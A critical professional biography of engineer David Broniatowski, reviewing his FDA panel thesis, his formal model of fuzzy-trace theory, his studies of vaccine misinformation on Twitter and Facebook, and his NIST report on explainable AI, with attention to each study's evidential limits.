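# David A. Broniatowski: A Professional Biography

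## MIT, expert panels and the work with Valerie Reyna, to 2018

David A. Broniatowski is an engineer at George Washington University (GW) in Washington, DC, and deputy director of TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI. He studies how people make sense of technical information, from clinical trial data to the output of AI systems. He is known mainly for his research on vaccine misinformation on social media and for a report on explainable AI that he wrote for NIST, the US standards institute.

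Broniatowski earned all four of his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His George Washington University profile lists a bachelor's degree in aeronautics and astronautics with information technology (2004), two master's degrees from 2006, one in aeronautics and astronautics and one in technology and policy, and a doctorate in engineering systems (2010). Engineering systems is the study of large systems, such as health care and military procurement, whose behaviour depends on people and institutions as well as technology. Christopher Magee, a professor of mechanical engineering and engineering systems, supervised his doctoral thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* (2010). In its acknowledgments, Broniatowski recalled that Magee took him in when he must have seemed "a brash, unfocused and certainly unfunded space cadet".

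### The thesis on expert panels

The thesis starts from the problem that no one person can understand all of a large technical system, so organizations divide the knowledge among specialists and then ask a committee to combine it. It was hard to study how committees do this. Much of the experimental work used groups of undergraduates, who tended to discuss what everyone already knew. Broniatowski doubted that such results applied to surgeons and statisticians with years of separate training, so he wanted to observe experts making real decisions.

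To do this, Broniatowski collected the transcripts of 37 meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel that reviews heart and circulatory devices, such as stents. The FDA convenes an advisory panel when its own staff lack the expertise to judge a new medical device. The manufacturer presents its trial results, FDA reviewers present their interpretation, and the panel members ask questions, discuss the device and vote. A court recorder takes down every word, and federal law makes the transcripts public.

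His first attempt to analyse them used latent semantic analysis, which places words and speakers in a geometric space according to which words occur together. For one meeting, it separated panel members from company and FDA representatives with only three of 26 people in the wrong group. But it was picking up people's roles in the meeting, which were already clear from the agenda, and could not reliably tell one panel member from another.

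So he turned to the Author-Topic model, a statistical method that other researchers had published in 2004. It treats each speaker as a mixture of topics and each topic as a mixture of words, and estimates both mixtures from the transcript. The program first assigns every word to a topic at random, then goes through the transcript repeatedly, reassigning each word. It is more likely to assign a word to a topic that already contains many instances of that word or many words from the same speaker. Broniatowski ran a thousand passes before using the output. A typical meeting had about 25,000 words and yielded between 10 and 35 topics.

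Panel members share a large vocabulary of procedure and cardiology, which obscured the differences between them. Broniatowski therefore made an important adjustment by adding a fictitious speaker named "committee" as a possible author of everything the voting members said. The model could then attribute the shared words to "committee" and the distinctive ones to each real person. The panel's conditions for approving a drug-coated stent at a 2003 meeting gave him a rough check that the topics were meaningful. The statistician's main topic centred on tables, numbers and denominators, and one condition was that the company correct the denominators in its tables. Most of the other members' topics also matched a condition, though two matched none.

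He built social networks from the topics. He linked two members if the model put them on the same topic more often than chance would predict, averaged over 200 samples from the model. He then pointed each link from the member who tended to talk about the topic first to the one who tended to talk about it later. A member with no outgoing links, called a "sink", was someone whose topics nobody else on the panel took up.

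Members of the same medical specialty talked alike. Across the 37 meetings, links within specialties were stronger than in a background distribution (p = 0.0045, so a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries). In the 11 meetings with at least two dissenters, people who voted the same way also talked alike (p = 0.015). Meetings where members of a specialty talked more alike tended to be those where people who voted the same way did too (rank correlation 0.79). Specialty by itself had no significant relation to how people voted (p = 0.83). Broniatowski took this to mean that training shapes how specialists interpret the data, and that their interpretation then shapes their votes. Broniatowski and Magee published this part of the work at a computing conference as *Analysis of Social Dynamics on FDA Panels Using Social Networks* (2010).

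The other main result was that, in the 17 meetings with a split vote, members of the losing side spoke later than members of the winning side (p = 0.0008), though not less (p = 0.86). They were also more often sinks (p = 0.026). At these meetings the chair usually picks someone to ask the first questions, often a person at one end of the table or next to a lead reviewer, and the turn then passes round the table. Concern about speaking order is old, and Broniatowski opened his chapter on the FDA with a rule from the Mishnah, the early code of Jewish law, that the judges on the side benches speak first in capital cases. Maimonides explained that if the greatest judge spoke first, the others might simply defer to him.

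The data don't establish that early speakers sway the panel. Nobody assigned the speaking order at random, and a chair who knows the members may have reasons for choosing who starts. The result was strong in the ten meetings that ended in rejection (p = 0.0025) but fell short of significance in the seven that ended in approval (p = 0.12), and these are very few meetings to draw conclusions from. Whether a member is a sink also partly reflects speaking order, because a person who speaks last has little chance of being followed by anyone. Broniatowski's own analysis supports this, since the number of outgoing arrows explained nothing further about the vote once he took speaking order into account.

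The findings about specialty have a similar weakness. Two cardiologists could talk and vote alike because their training gave them the same vocabulary and opinions, without either having persuaded the other. The changes within a day's meeting are more suggestive. At one meeting in April 2004, surgeons and cardiologists formed distinct blocs before lunch, and the blocs broke up in the afternoon, perhaps because each side was trying to win over the other. But a transcript can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and Broniatowski acknowledged that it also leaves out body language, tone of voice and whatever people chose to hide. He also built a computer simulation of a panel, in which dissenters spoke later than the majority only when there was a fixed speaking order. This shows that his explanation is coherent, but the simulation assumes the theory and so can't confirm it.

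Broniatowski and Magee returned to the subject in 2013 with "Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on FDA Advisory Committees?", a paper in the *American Journal of Therapeutics* that drew on the thesis. Broniatowski was by then a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University. Where a member sits affects when that member speaks and votes, so a seating plan might affect the outcome. He told MIT News that "someone has to speak first" and will probably have some influence, and that learning how such influence works would be better than trying to remove it. That advice is sensible if the effect is real, which a trial that assigned seats at random would test.

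By 2015 he was at GW, in the Department of Engineering Management and Systems Engineering. There he directs the Decision Making and Systems Architecture Laboratory, which studies risky choices, group decisions, complex systems and the behavioural side of epidemics.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

In his thesis, Broniatowski argued that experts vote according to their interpretation of the data, but he did not explain what an interpretation is or how a person gets from numbers to one. Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, had been working on that question for decades with Charles Brainerd, and by 2014 she and Broniatowski were publishing together.

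They started from fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd developed. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once, a verbatim representation of the exact detail, such as "a 2/3 probability that 600 people will die", and a gist representation of the simple, bottom-line meaning the person takes from it, such as "some people may die". In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) argues that adults prefer to decide by the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, and use finer detail only when the simple version leaves the options tied. People then judge which option is better by values held in long-term memory, such as "saving lives is good".

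The standard illustration is a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain; the other has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most people take the certain option. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that 600 do, most people gamble. Psychologists call this change in preference the framing effect. In terms of gist, the first choice is between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours certainty, while the second is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble.

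Reyna argues that the framing effect is a by-product of thinking about what numbers mean, rather than a result of poor arithmetic. She points out that children, given spinners and toy prizes, choose roughly by expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability), and that the effect appears as they grow up.

The Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, is a harder test. In it, people choose first between A and B and then between C and D.

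| Option | What it offers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | $1,000,000 |
| B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1,390,000 |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | $110,000 |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing | $500,000 |

Many people choose A and then D. Either choice is defensible, but the two together break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. Write u for how much a person values a sum of money. Preferring A to B means that u($1m) is greater than 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0). Subtract 0.89 u($1m) from both sides, and what remains is

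0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from the expected utilities of C and D gives the same inequality as the condition for preferring C. So anyone who takes A should take C, however cautious they are. The two problems differ only in that an 89% chance of $1 million, common to both options, has become an 89% chance of nothing.

In fuzzy-trace theory, that change matters because it alters the gist. People see the first choice as "some money" (A) against "some money or perhaps none" (B), and they take A. In the second choice, both C and D are "some money or none", so people look more closely. They see that $5 million is more than $1 million and that 10% and 11% are about the same, and they take D.

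### The formal model

Broniatowski and Reyna set out to formalize this account mathematically. They published a first version, *A Mathematical Formalization of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, in 2014 and the full version in the journal *Decision* in 2018. According to *Abstraction*, a later commentary, the formalization incorporated ideas from software and systems engineering, which Broniatowski presumably contributed.

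The model encodes each option at three levels of precision. The categorical level records only whether there is some or none of something, and the ordinal level records whether there is more or less of it. At the interval level, the model computes expected values. When an outcome fits several categories, the model uses the narrowest, so it represents "a 10% chance of no money" as "possibly no money". The categories form a lattice, a ranking in which some pairs have no order. A second ranking, by value, shows which categories people prefer.

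The 2014 version could predict which option most people would choose but not by how large a margin. Broniatowski and Reyna (2015), in *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, added the margin. Each level casts a vote: −1 for the safer option, +1 for the riskier one, 0 if it can't decide. The probability that a person takes the riskier option is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b)),

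where x is the list of three votes, a is the weight on each, and b is the person's general taste for risk.

In *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Broniatowski and Reyna (2016) give the example of a choice between $180 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $250 and a 10% chance of nothing. The categorical level favors the certain $180. The ordinal level favors neither option, because the gamble offers more money but a lower chance of getting it. The interval level favors the gamble, because its expected value is $225. If the levels have equal weight, these preferences cancel out and the choice depends on b. When b is 0.25, which represents a slight liking for risk, the model predicts that 56% of people will gamble.

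With equal weights, the same arithmetic again predicts a draw in Allais's first problem, because the categorical vote goes to A, the ordinal level is tied and the interval vote goes to B. To predict the majority preference for A that the paradox involves, the model needs either a heavier weight on the categorical level or an assumption that people dislike risk. The heavier weight fits the theory, which holds that simple gist usually dominates, but it means that part of the explanation comes from the weights. The model handles the second problem more easily, since expected value favours D whatever the result at the ordinal level.

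The model did better on experiments that alter the wording of the disease problem. Removing the words "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" leaves the expected value unchanged but eliminates the contrast between some and none. All three votes become 0, so the framing effect should vanish, as it did in several replications. If the problem keeps only those words and drops the chance of saving 600, the categorical and ordinal votes both favour certainty, and the effect should double. In the studies that the 2015 paper analysed, the fitted strength of the effect rose from 0.6 to 1.2. Prospect theory, the best-known rival account, developed by Kahneman and Tversky, predicts no change in either case.

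For the full version, *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018), Broniatowski and Reyna systematically reviewed the published experiments on framing and the Allais paradox. The model correctly predicted 82 of 88 pairs of studies (93%), covering 16 variations on the effects, and 153 of 170 individual studies (90%). Because so flexible a model might fit anything, they had checked it in the 2016 paper with the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. The model scored 13,491 when every study had its own values of a and b, and 13,409 when studies were grouped by features such as age, nationality and experimental design. Pure guessing scored 14,982, so the grouped version fit well enough to justify its parameters. Still, nearly all of these tests used results already in print, which covered only some of the possible wordings of the problem.

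### DeKay's experiments

Two psychologists at Ohio State University, Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou, counted how many of the possible comparisons between wordings the 2018 review covered. A description of the certain option can mention the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both, and so can a description of the gamble. That gives nine wordings for gains, nine for losses, and 81 ways of comparing a gain with a loss. Dou and DeKay (2019), in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, noted that the review had results for only seven of the 81.

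They also had a simpler model. It scores a description +1 if it gives only the good part, −1 if it gives only the bad part and 0 if it gives both, then subtracts the certain option's score from the gamble's. In the usual disease problem, the result is −1 for gains and +1 for losses, which is the framing effect. If the gamble's description omits the zero part, the result is 0 in both frames. If it gives only the zero part, the effect doubles. The model makes the same predictions as Broniatowski and Reyna's, without votes or lattices. Dou reported in *Risky Choice Framing Effect is Partially a Result of Mismatched Options* that the simple score accounted for the studies in the 2018 review so well that gain or loss wording made no further difference.

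New data gave less clear results. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), DeKay and Dou tested all the wordings on 906 people recruited online and 521 students. The score again predicted choices well, but a framing effect remained after they controlled for it, even when both options were completely described and fuzzy-trace theory predicts no effect. Only 97 people had seen those complete descriptions, so DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. With the usual wording, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time for gains and 47.5% for losses. With complete descriptions the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the effect shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

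The model's core idea holds up rather well against DeKay's results. Across his conditions, the share of choices for the gamble ranged from 11% to 82%, and the two extremes came from the wordings that leave only the contrast between some and none, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. DeKay grants that the fuzzy-trace versions and their closest rivals handle the wording effects reasonably well, which prospect theory does not. But Broniatowski and Reyna had not said how people compare "400 people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved", and by DeKay's reading their rules imply that the second sounds better, which is hard to believe. He tried three ways of filling this gap, but none removed the leftover effect.

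A version of the simple score that treats "400 will not be saved" as less bad than "none saved", by an amount estimated from the data, did remove it. DeKay had not registered this version in advance, which is a reason for caution, but it also outperformed the fuzzy-trace versions on the 2024 data. If this version holds up, people weigh how good or bad a description sounds by degrees, and the formal model's sharp categories are an approximation.

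A related objection is that framing effects arise because people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Fuzzy-trace researchers Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) respond in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* that people who understand the two frames as equivalent still show the effect. This response doesn't explain why an effect should persist when the options are described completely, since fuzzy-trace theory's own categories are balanced in that case.

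Their main experiment raises a different problem for the model. They gave framing and Allais problems to 648 students and 259 certified public accountants, who work with probabilities and expected values. Both groups showed both effects, and the accountants were no more resistant on a business problem than on the disease problem. Reyna and colleagues count this in favour of the theory, which predicts that experts rely on gist. But in Broniatowski and Reyna's step-by-step account from 2016, only people low in numeracy (skill with numbers) follow the frame, while numerate people choose according to their taste for risk. The accountants followed the frame, although they are about as numerate a group as one could recruit.

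## Vaccine misinformation and the design of social media platforms, 2018 to 2024

Fuzzy-trace theory implies that a message with a clear gist should spread further than one that only lists facts, and Broniatowski used social media to test this outside the laboratory. In 2016 he, Karen Hilyard and Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, published a study of news articles about the 2015 measles outbreak at Disneyland in California. Articles that claimed to give both sides of the vaccine debate while conveying a clear gist spread well. Edelson, Reyna and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan* that the effect of gist went beyond that of stories and vivid images.

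Views of vaccines on Twitter did not match the polls, though the platform had also looked like a way to track public opinion. In a 2019 talk, *Hidden Agendas for Online Vaccination*, Broniatowski contrasted the broad agreement in surveys that vaccines are safe and effective with the "hotbed" of anti-vaccine activity online. Dredze, Sandra Quinn of the University of Maryland and several others joined Broniatowski to investigate whether bots (automated accounts) were amplifying that activity.

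### Trolls, bots and vaccine tweets

Broniatowski's team published *Weaponized Health Communication* in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2018. They drew on 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017 and classified the accounts behind them in two ways. First, they took seven public lists of known bots and trolls (people who hide their identity to stir up discord) and compared how often the listed accounts used words containing "vax" or "vacc" with how often those words appeared in randomly chosen tweets from the same period. Some of the trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, a government-backed Russian company that runs online influence operations. Second, they ran the accounts behind about 10,000 vaccine tweets through Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. They treated a score below 20% as human, a score above 80% as a bot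 and anything in between as unknown.

The Russian trolls were 22 times more likely than average users to tweet about vaccines, and they argued both sides. "Content polluters", accounts that spread malware and unsolicited advertising, posted anti-vaccine messages 75% more often than the average non-bot user, possibly because such messages attract clicks.

The clearest evidence of trolling came from the hashtag #VaccinateUS, which appeared 25 times in a database of deleted Russian troll tweets that NBC News had published. A search of Twitter in February 2018 found only five uses, which suggested that Twitter had removed the rest. Archives yielded 253 messages from more than 100 accounts, many with common American names. According to Healio (2018), a medical news site, 43% of the messages were pro-vaccine, 38% anti-vaccine and 19% neutral. Many tied vaccines to American political divisions,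 including one that complained that only the elite get "clean" vaccines.

David Gorski, a surgeon who has long written about the anti-vaccine movement, objected to news reports that made the operation sound enormous. In *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines?* (2018), on the blog Respectful Insolence, he pointed out that the known bots and trolls accounted for only 899 tweets in three years. His criticism is fair, because most people rarely tweet about vaccines, so an account can do so 22 times as often and still not do it much. A later study by other researchers also supports his point. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, only 2% of the Russian accounts posing as liberal opponents of Donald Trump mentioned vaccines.

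A more serious weakness is that the team could not classify most of the accounts. Those with intermediate or missing Botometer scores made up 93% of the random sample and were the most anti-vaccine. In the introduction, the team describes them as exhibiting "malicious behaviors", but in the discussion it concedes that it can't claim that all, or even most, of them are malicious. Gorski suspected that many were human activists who tweet so much that a program might mistake them for machines. If so, a small number of committed people posting a great deal would explain the mismatch with the polls.

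The team also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Broniatowski told MedCity News that they had not designed the study to look at effects on vaccination and could not discern the trolls' intent, though he spoke to PBS of "a very strong suspicion" that the trolls wanted discord. He estimated for Gizmodo that the tweets had received millions of impressions. According to KQED, Twitter replied that its filters may have kept many users from seeing them. Broniatowski advised health officials not to argue with such accounts because arguing might amplify their messages, a plausible concern that the study did not test.

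### Facebook's removal policy

In 2019 George Washington University founded the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, with money from the Knight Foundation, to study how digital platforms affect public debate. The university lists Broniatowski among the institute's social media researchers, and by 2023 he was giving the institute as his second affiliation. A Knight grant through the institute helped pay for his largest study of a platform, which was about Facebook.

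Facebook adopted its first policy on vaccine misinformation in March 2019. GW researchers compared 172 pages in the six months before and after the policy and found that it moderately reduced likes on anti-vaccine posts, Contemporary Pediatrics reported. The company went further during the pandemic, removing Stop Mandatory Vaccination, a page with more than 360,000 members, on 18 November 2020. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that kept posting them, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to all vaccines.

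Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) evaluated these removals in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, published in *Science Advances*. They used a comparative interrupted time series, which estimates a policy's effect when an experiment isn't possible. The researcher fits a statistical model to the weekly figures from before the policy and uses it to project what would have happened without the policy. The gap between the projected and actual figures is the apparent effect. Because other events might have caused that gap, the researcher also measures the gap for a comparison group that the policy didn't target, then calculates the difference between the two.

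The comparison group here was pro-vaccine pages and groups, whose members would also react to vaccine news. The team found 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, and 92 anti-vaccine and 8 pro-vaccine groups. They downloaded about 710,000 posts through CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook ran for studying public content. They estimated the trend from the year up to 15 November 2020 and tested the following 15 months against it. They also counted each post's engagements by adding up its likes, other reactions, comments and shares.

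In the table below, a value of 1.00 would mean that the actual figure matched the projection. The last column shows the anti-vaccine figure divided by the pro-vaccine one, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Measure | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine | Anti-vaccine relative to pro-vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in pages | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |
| Engagements in pages | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.94 (0.36–2.45) |
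| Posts in groups | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) |
| Engagements in groups | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.22 (0.94–1.56) |

By February 2022, Facebook had removed 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the anti-vaccine groups, and posting had fallen well below the projections. But total engagement had not clearly fallen on the pages or in the groups, and in the groups it was a third higher than projected.

This result is much weaker for pages than it sounds. The interval of 0.36 to 2.45 is consistent with the policy having cut engagement by almost two-thirds or more than doubled it. Lorien Abroms, a co-author, said in the university's press release that people were "equally likely to engage with vaccine misinformation" before and after the removals, but the page data are too imprecise to support that claim. The interval for groups is narrower and suggests little or no benefit, but it depends on only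 eight pro-vaccine groups.

An early version of the paper, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022), instead reported that engagement with anti-vaccine pages first dropped to 23% of its earlier level and then recovered over six months. An average over 15 months hides such a temporary drop. The safest reading is that the removals may have worked for a while, but that nobody has shown a lasting effect.

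The anti-vaccine content that remained on Facebook was in some respects worse. The odds that a post in an anti-vaccine group linked to a low-credibility website rose by 21% relative to the earlier trend. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, platforms with looser rules, roughly tripled on pages and in groups. Claims of severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines became more common on pages, but this change is hard to attribute to Facebook because hardly anyone had received a COVID-19 vaccine before the policy began.

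The removals coincided with the vaccine rollout and then with vaccine mandates, which makes the policy's effect hard to isolate throughout the study. The comparison with pro-vaccine pages corrects for these events only if they affected both sides equally, and mandates probably angered opponents more than they excited supporters. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds of posts about school mandates doubled. Facebook's policy may therefore have reduced engagement while mandates raised it again. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine pages, and if the policy reduced activity in the comparison group, the comparison understates its effect.

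CrowdTangle covered only public pages and groups. Five of the anti-vaccine groups went private during the study, and Broniatowski and colleagues made no claims about private spaces. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of exposure, since many people read a post without reacting and a few comment repeatedly.

### The architecture argument

Broniatowski attributes the result to the platform's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts and the routes content can take through them. Facebook has three layers. The top layer is pages, where only administrators can post and which often link to one another. The middle layer is groups, which pages can run and where any member can post. The bottom layer is users' newsfeeds, which rank posts partly by the reactions they get. The architecture is flexible in that when Facebook closes one route to a piece of content, users can easily open another.

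In the university's 2023 press release, *Facebook's design makes it unable to control misinformation*, Broniatowski compared the platform to a building. An airport is designed to move people to their gates, a stadium to gather them for a show, and Facebook to help motivated people form communities and exchange information on any subject. Vaccine opponents were therefore "just using the system the way it's designed to be used". On this view, deleting posts or adjusting the ranking algorithm will achieve little while the design stays the same. He proposed that industry, government and community organizations develop "building codes" for platforms, much as they have for fire and sanitation.

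In the *Science Advances* paper, the team looked for this flexibility in each layer. Links between anti-vaccine pages fell to 30% of the expected odds, but the network of pages did not break into separate pieces. In the middle layer, the team looked for pages and groups that routinely posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, a sign of coordination. They derived this threshold from the times between successive shares of the same link across Facebook. These times fitted a mixture of two patterns, with averages of about 10 and 227 seconds, and a gap of under 33 seconds was more likely to belong to the faster one. Coordinated sharing fell to 41% of the expected odds and the network broke up, but new groups and links then reconnected the pieces.

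The evidence from the newsfeed is harder to interpret. In September 2020, Facebook reportedly stopped counting angry reactions when it ranked posts. The odds of an angry reaction on anti-vaccine pages then fell by about half, while the odds of other reactions rose by 43%. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that anti-vaccine users had found a way around the change. A simpler explanation is that the newsfeed presumably showed people fewer infuriating posts once anger stopped counting, so angry reactions would have fallen without anyone adapting. But angry reactions rose in pro-vaccine groups, which counts against this explanation.

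These findings describe how anti-vaccine content could survive the removals. They can't establish that architecture mattered more than rules or algorithms, because Facebook had the same basic architecture throughout. Strong demand might have been enough to sustain the content on any platform. The team's simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that removals shifted demand to the surviving pages and groups instead of reducing it.

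Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attempted a better test of the theory by comparing platforms with different designs in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Twitter has no hierarchy of pages and groups, and anyone can retweet anyone, so under the theory moderation should work even less well there than on Facebook. The researchers analysed more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022 and grouped the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. After Twitter began removing content and suspending repeat offenders, the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets. But the share from sceptical communities as a whole rose from about 25% to about 60%, and their retweets per follower rose by a factor of roughly 2.5.

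This fits the prediction, although the anti-vaccine share would also rise if pro-vaccine users lost interest, as they might well have done by the end of 2022. Twitter and Facebook differ in their users and enforcement as well as their architecture. Broniatowski and colleagues cautiously describe the results as associations consistent with an ineffective policy.

Other research is divided. McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation on Twitter fell after the company suddenly removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021, following the attack on the US Capitol. An internal Facebook study found that a mass removal of accounts reduced the spread of hateful content to certain audiences. Other studies of Facebook found no effect on engagement, the volume of content, or both. Moderation seems to have worked better on Reddit, which has a more tree-like structure, a result the architecture theory also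 predicts. The theory is promising but far from proven, because there are so few platforms to compare.

### Why people share misleading articles

If demand keeps misinformation alive, it matters why people share it. In fuzzy-trace theory, a message can be accurate in its details and still have a false gist. Edelson and colleagues give the example of a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every detail was correct, but the headline wrongly implied that the vaccine had killed him. People also share stories because they believe the point, even when they know the stories are literally false.

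Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested the theory in *The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online*, which combines two correlational studies with two experiments. The correlational studies used Facebook data to check whether articles that were shared more often had textual proxies for a clear gist. The experiments tested whether a clear gist can also stop people from sharing. Participants saw a misleading article with one of three kinds of correction. A gist correction explained why the article was false, a simple one stated only that it was false, and a verbatim one supplied detailed facts and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The gist correction reduced people's intentions to share the article. In the second experiment, it did so again and also made people less likely to endorse the misinformation.

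Health agencies can easily follow the practical advice to give a verdict and the reason for it together. The experiments are less decisive as a test of fuzzy-trace theory. The gist correction was the only one that offered both a verdict and a reason, since the simple correction gave no reason and the verbatim one gave facts without a verdict. The result could therefore be explained without a theory of gist, if people find an explained conclusion more persuasive. The experiments also varied the corrections rather than the articles, so the claim that a clear gist makes misinformation spread still depends on the correlational studies, in which articles with a clearer gist may also have differed in other ways.

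## Explainable AI: the NIST report and the experiments, 2019 to 2024

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that experts decide by gist even when their jobs require them to calculate. Broniatowski tested this at NASA with Deniz Marti, then a doctoral student at GW. They asked about the danger to spacecraft from micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD), small objects that can puncture a hull at high speed. In a talk titled *Expertise Transfer at NASA*, Marti said the work was useful because about half of the agency's staff would probably retire within a decade, and NASA needed to pass on what they knew.

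Marti and Broniatowski (2020), in *Does gist drive NASA experts' design decisions?*, surveyed 41 NASA employees and 233 non-experts. In both groups, decisions about a mission's design were associated with people's qualitative sense of the risk but not with their numerical estimates. In an earlier conference paper, *How Do NASA Engineers Perceive MMOD Risks?* (2018), the NASA staff's average estimate of the chance of debris penetrating the spacecraft was 22%, closer to the mission requirement of less than 24% than to the historical figure of 29% for International Space Station missions. The laypeople's average estimate was 29%.

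The non-experts also took part in an experiment in which some saw only numbers and others saw the numbers with an expert's gist. The gist changed how participants perceived the risk, but numbers alone did not. According to Marti's talk, the people who saw the gist also made decisions similar to the experts'.

These results support the claim that experts use gist, but they give weaker support to the claim that experts use it more than other people do, since the same pattern appeared in both groups. With only 41 experts, the survey could easily have missed a modest link between numbers and decisions. Laypeople who learn what a NASA engineer thinks may also defer to the engineer, whatever form the opinion takes.

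### Explanation and interpretation

If engineers decide by gist, an AI system that gives them a precise probability or a full account of its calculations may still leave them unsure what to do. Broniatowski (2021) applied this idea to machine learning in a report for NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Lawmakers at the time wanted automated decisions to come with reasons, and US law already required lenders to explain credit refusals to applicants.

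Broniatowski argued that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements, although computer scientists often used "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced a system's output, while an interpretation is an account of what the output means for a person's purpose, given that person's goals and values.

His simplest example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The mechanic needs an explanation, though, because a diagnostic code can help show whether the fault lies in the engine or only in the sensor.

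In a medical example that shows the role of values, a model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, the weight the model gave each one and the sum. An interpretation for the doctor would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, that they may cause side effects, and that needless use harms other people by promoting resistance. An experienced doctor might still prescribe them to an especially vulnerable patient, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry.

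Users differ in which of these they can use. A developer with no medical training can use the weights to find a bug but may not see what an error would mean for a patient. A doctor with no training in machine learning can see what the error would mean but may not be able to use the weights to find the bug. Someone with both kinds of knowledge can work from the explanation to the meaning. Skill with numbers and enjoyment of mental effort also matter. Broniatowski therefore concluded that no single measure of interpretability will suit everyone and that designers should fit the output to the audience.

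He found a precedent in the work of Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers cope with complex systems such as nuclear power plants and described a hierarchy that runs from a system's purpose down to its physical parts. For a lending system, Broniatowski's version starts with the loan recommendation and descends through the credit score, the neural network and the computation to the machine. One moves down a level to learn how the system does something and up a level to learn why.

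The two ideas are not fully independent. In another of his examples, an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, and the remedy is to build one. That advice helps only if the algorithm recommended rejection because of the missing history. If it relied on the applicant's postcode instead, the interpretation would be false, even though it is simple and meaningful. Someone therefore has to check the interpretation against the mechanism, even if the user never sees the mechanism.

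### Reading a table of classifiers

Broniatowski also used an invented table to show how an expert reads numbers. In his example, a social media company wants to remove malicious accounts automatically and is comparing four classifiers, which are programs that sort accounts into malicious and innocent. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a program sorts correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the program flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

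| Measure | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | k-nearest neighbour | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.267 | 0.732 | 0.524 | 0.907 |
| Precision | 0.563 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Recall | 0.897 | 0.716 | 0.637 | 0.617 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.722 | 0.718 |

A novice who applies a rule, such as "take the highest F1", will choose the support vector machine. An expert, in Broniatowski's account, notices three things that the rule misses. Because the two classes are equally common, the k-nearest neighbour program's accuracy of 52.4% is barely better than a coin toss, so its gist is "no accuracy". Naive Bayes is only 26.7% accurate, but swapping its labels raises this to 73.3% and makes it useful. The support vector machine's perfect precision is "too good to be true" and may point to a mistake in the program. Since removing an innocent account is worse than missing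 a malicious one, the expert wants high precision from a program that seems sound, and chooses logistic regression.

The figures contradict the lesson about expertise, plausible as it is. In a sample of 500 malicious and 500 innocent accounts, a Naive Bayes program with the recall and precision in the table would catch about 449 of the malicious accounts and wrongly flag about 348 innocent ones. Its accuracy would be about 60%, and swapping its labels would lower it. No mix of malicious and innocent accounts could bring its accuracy down to 26.7%. The same calculation gives the k-nearest neighbour program an accuracy of about 76%, far better than a coin toss.

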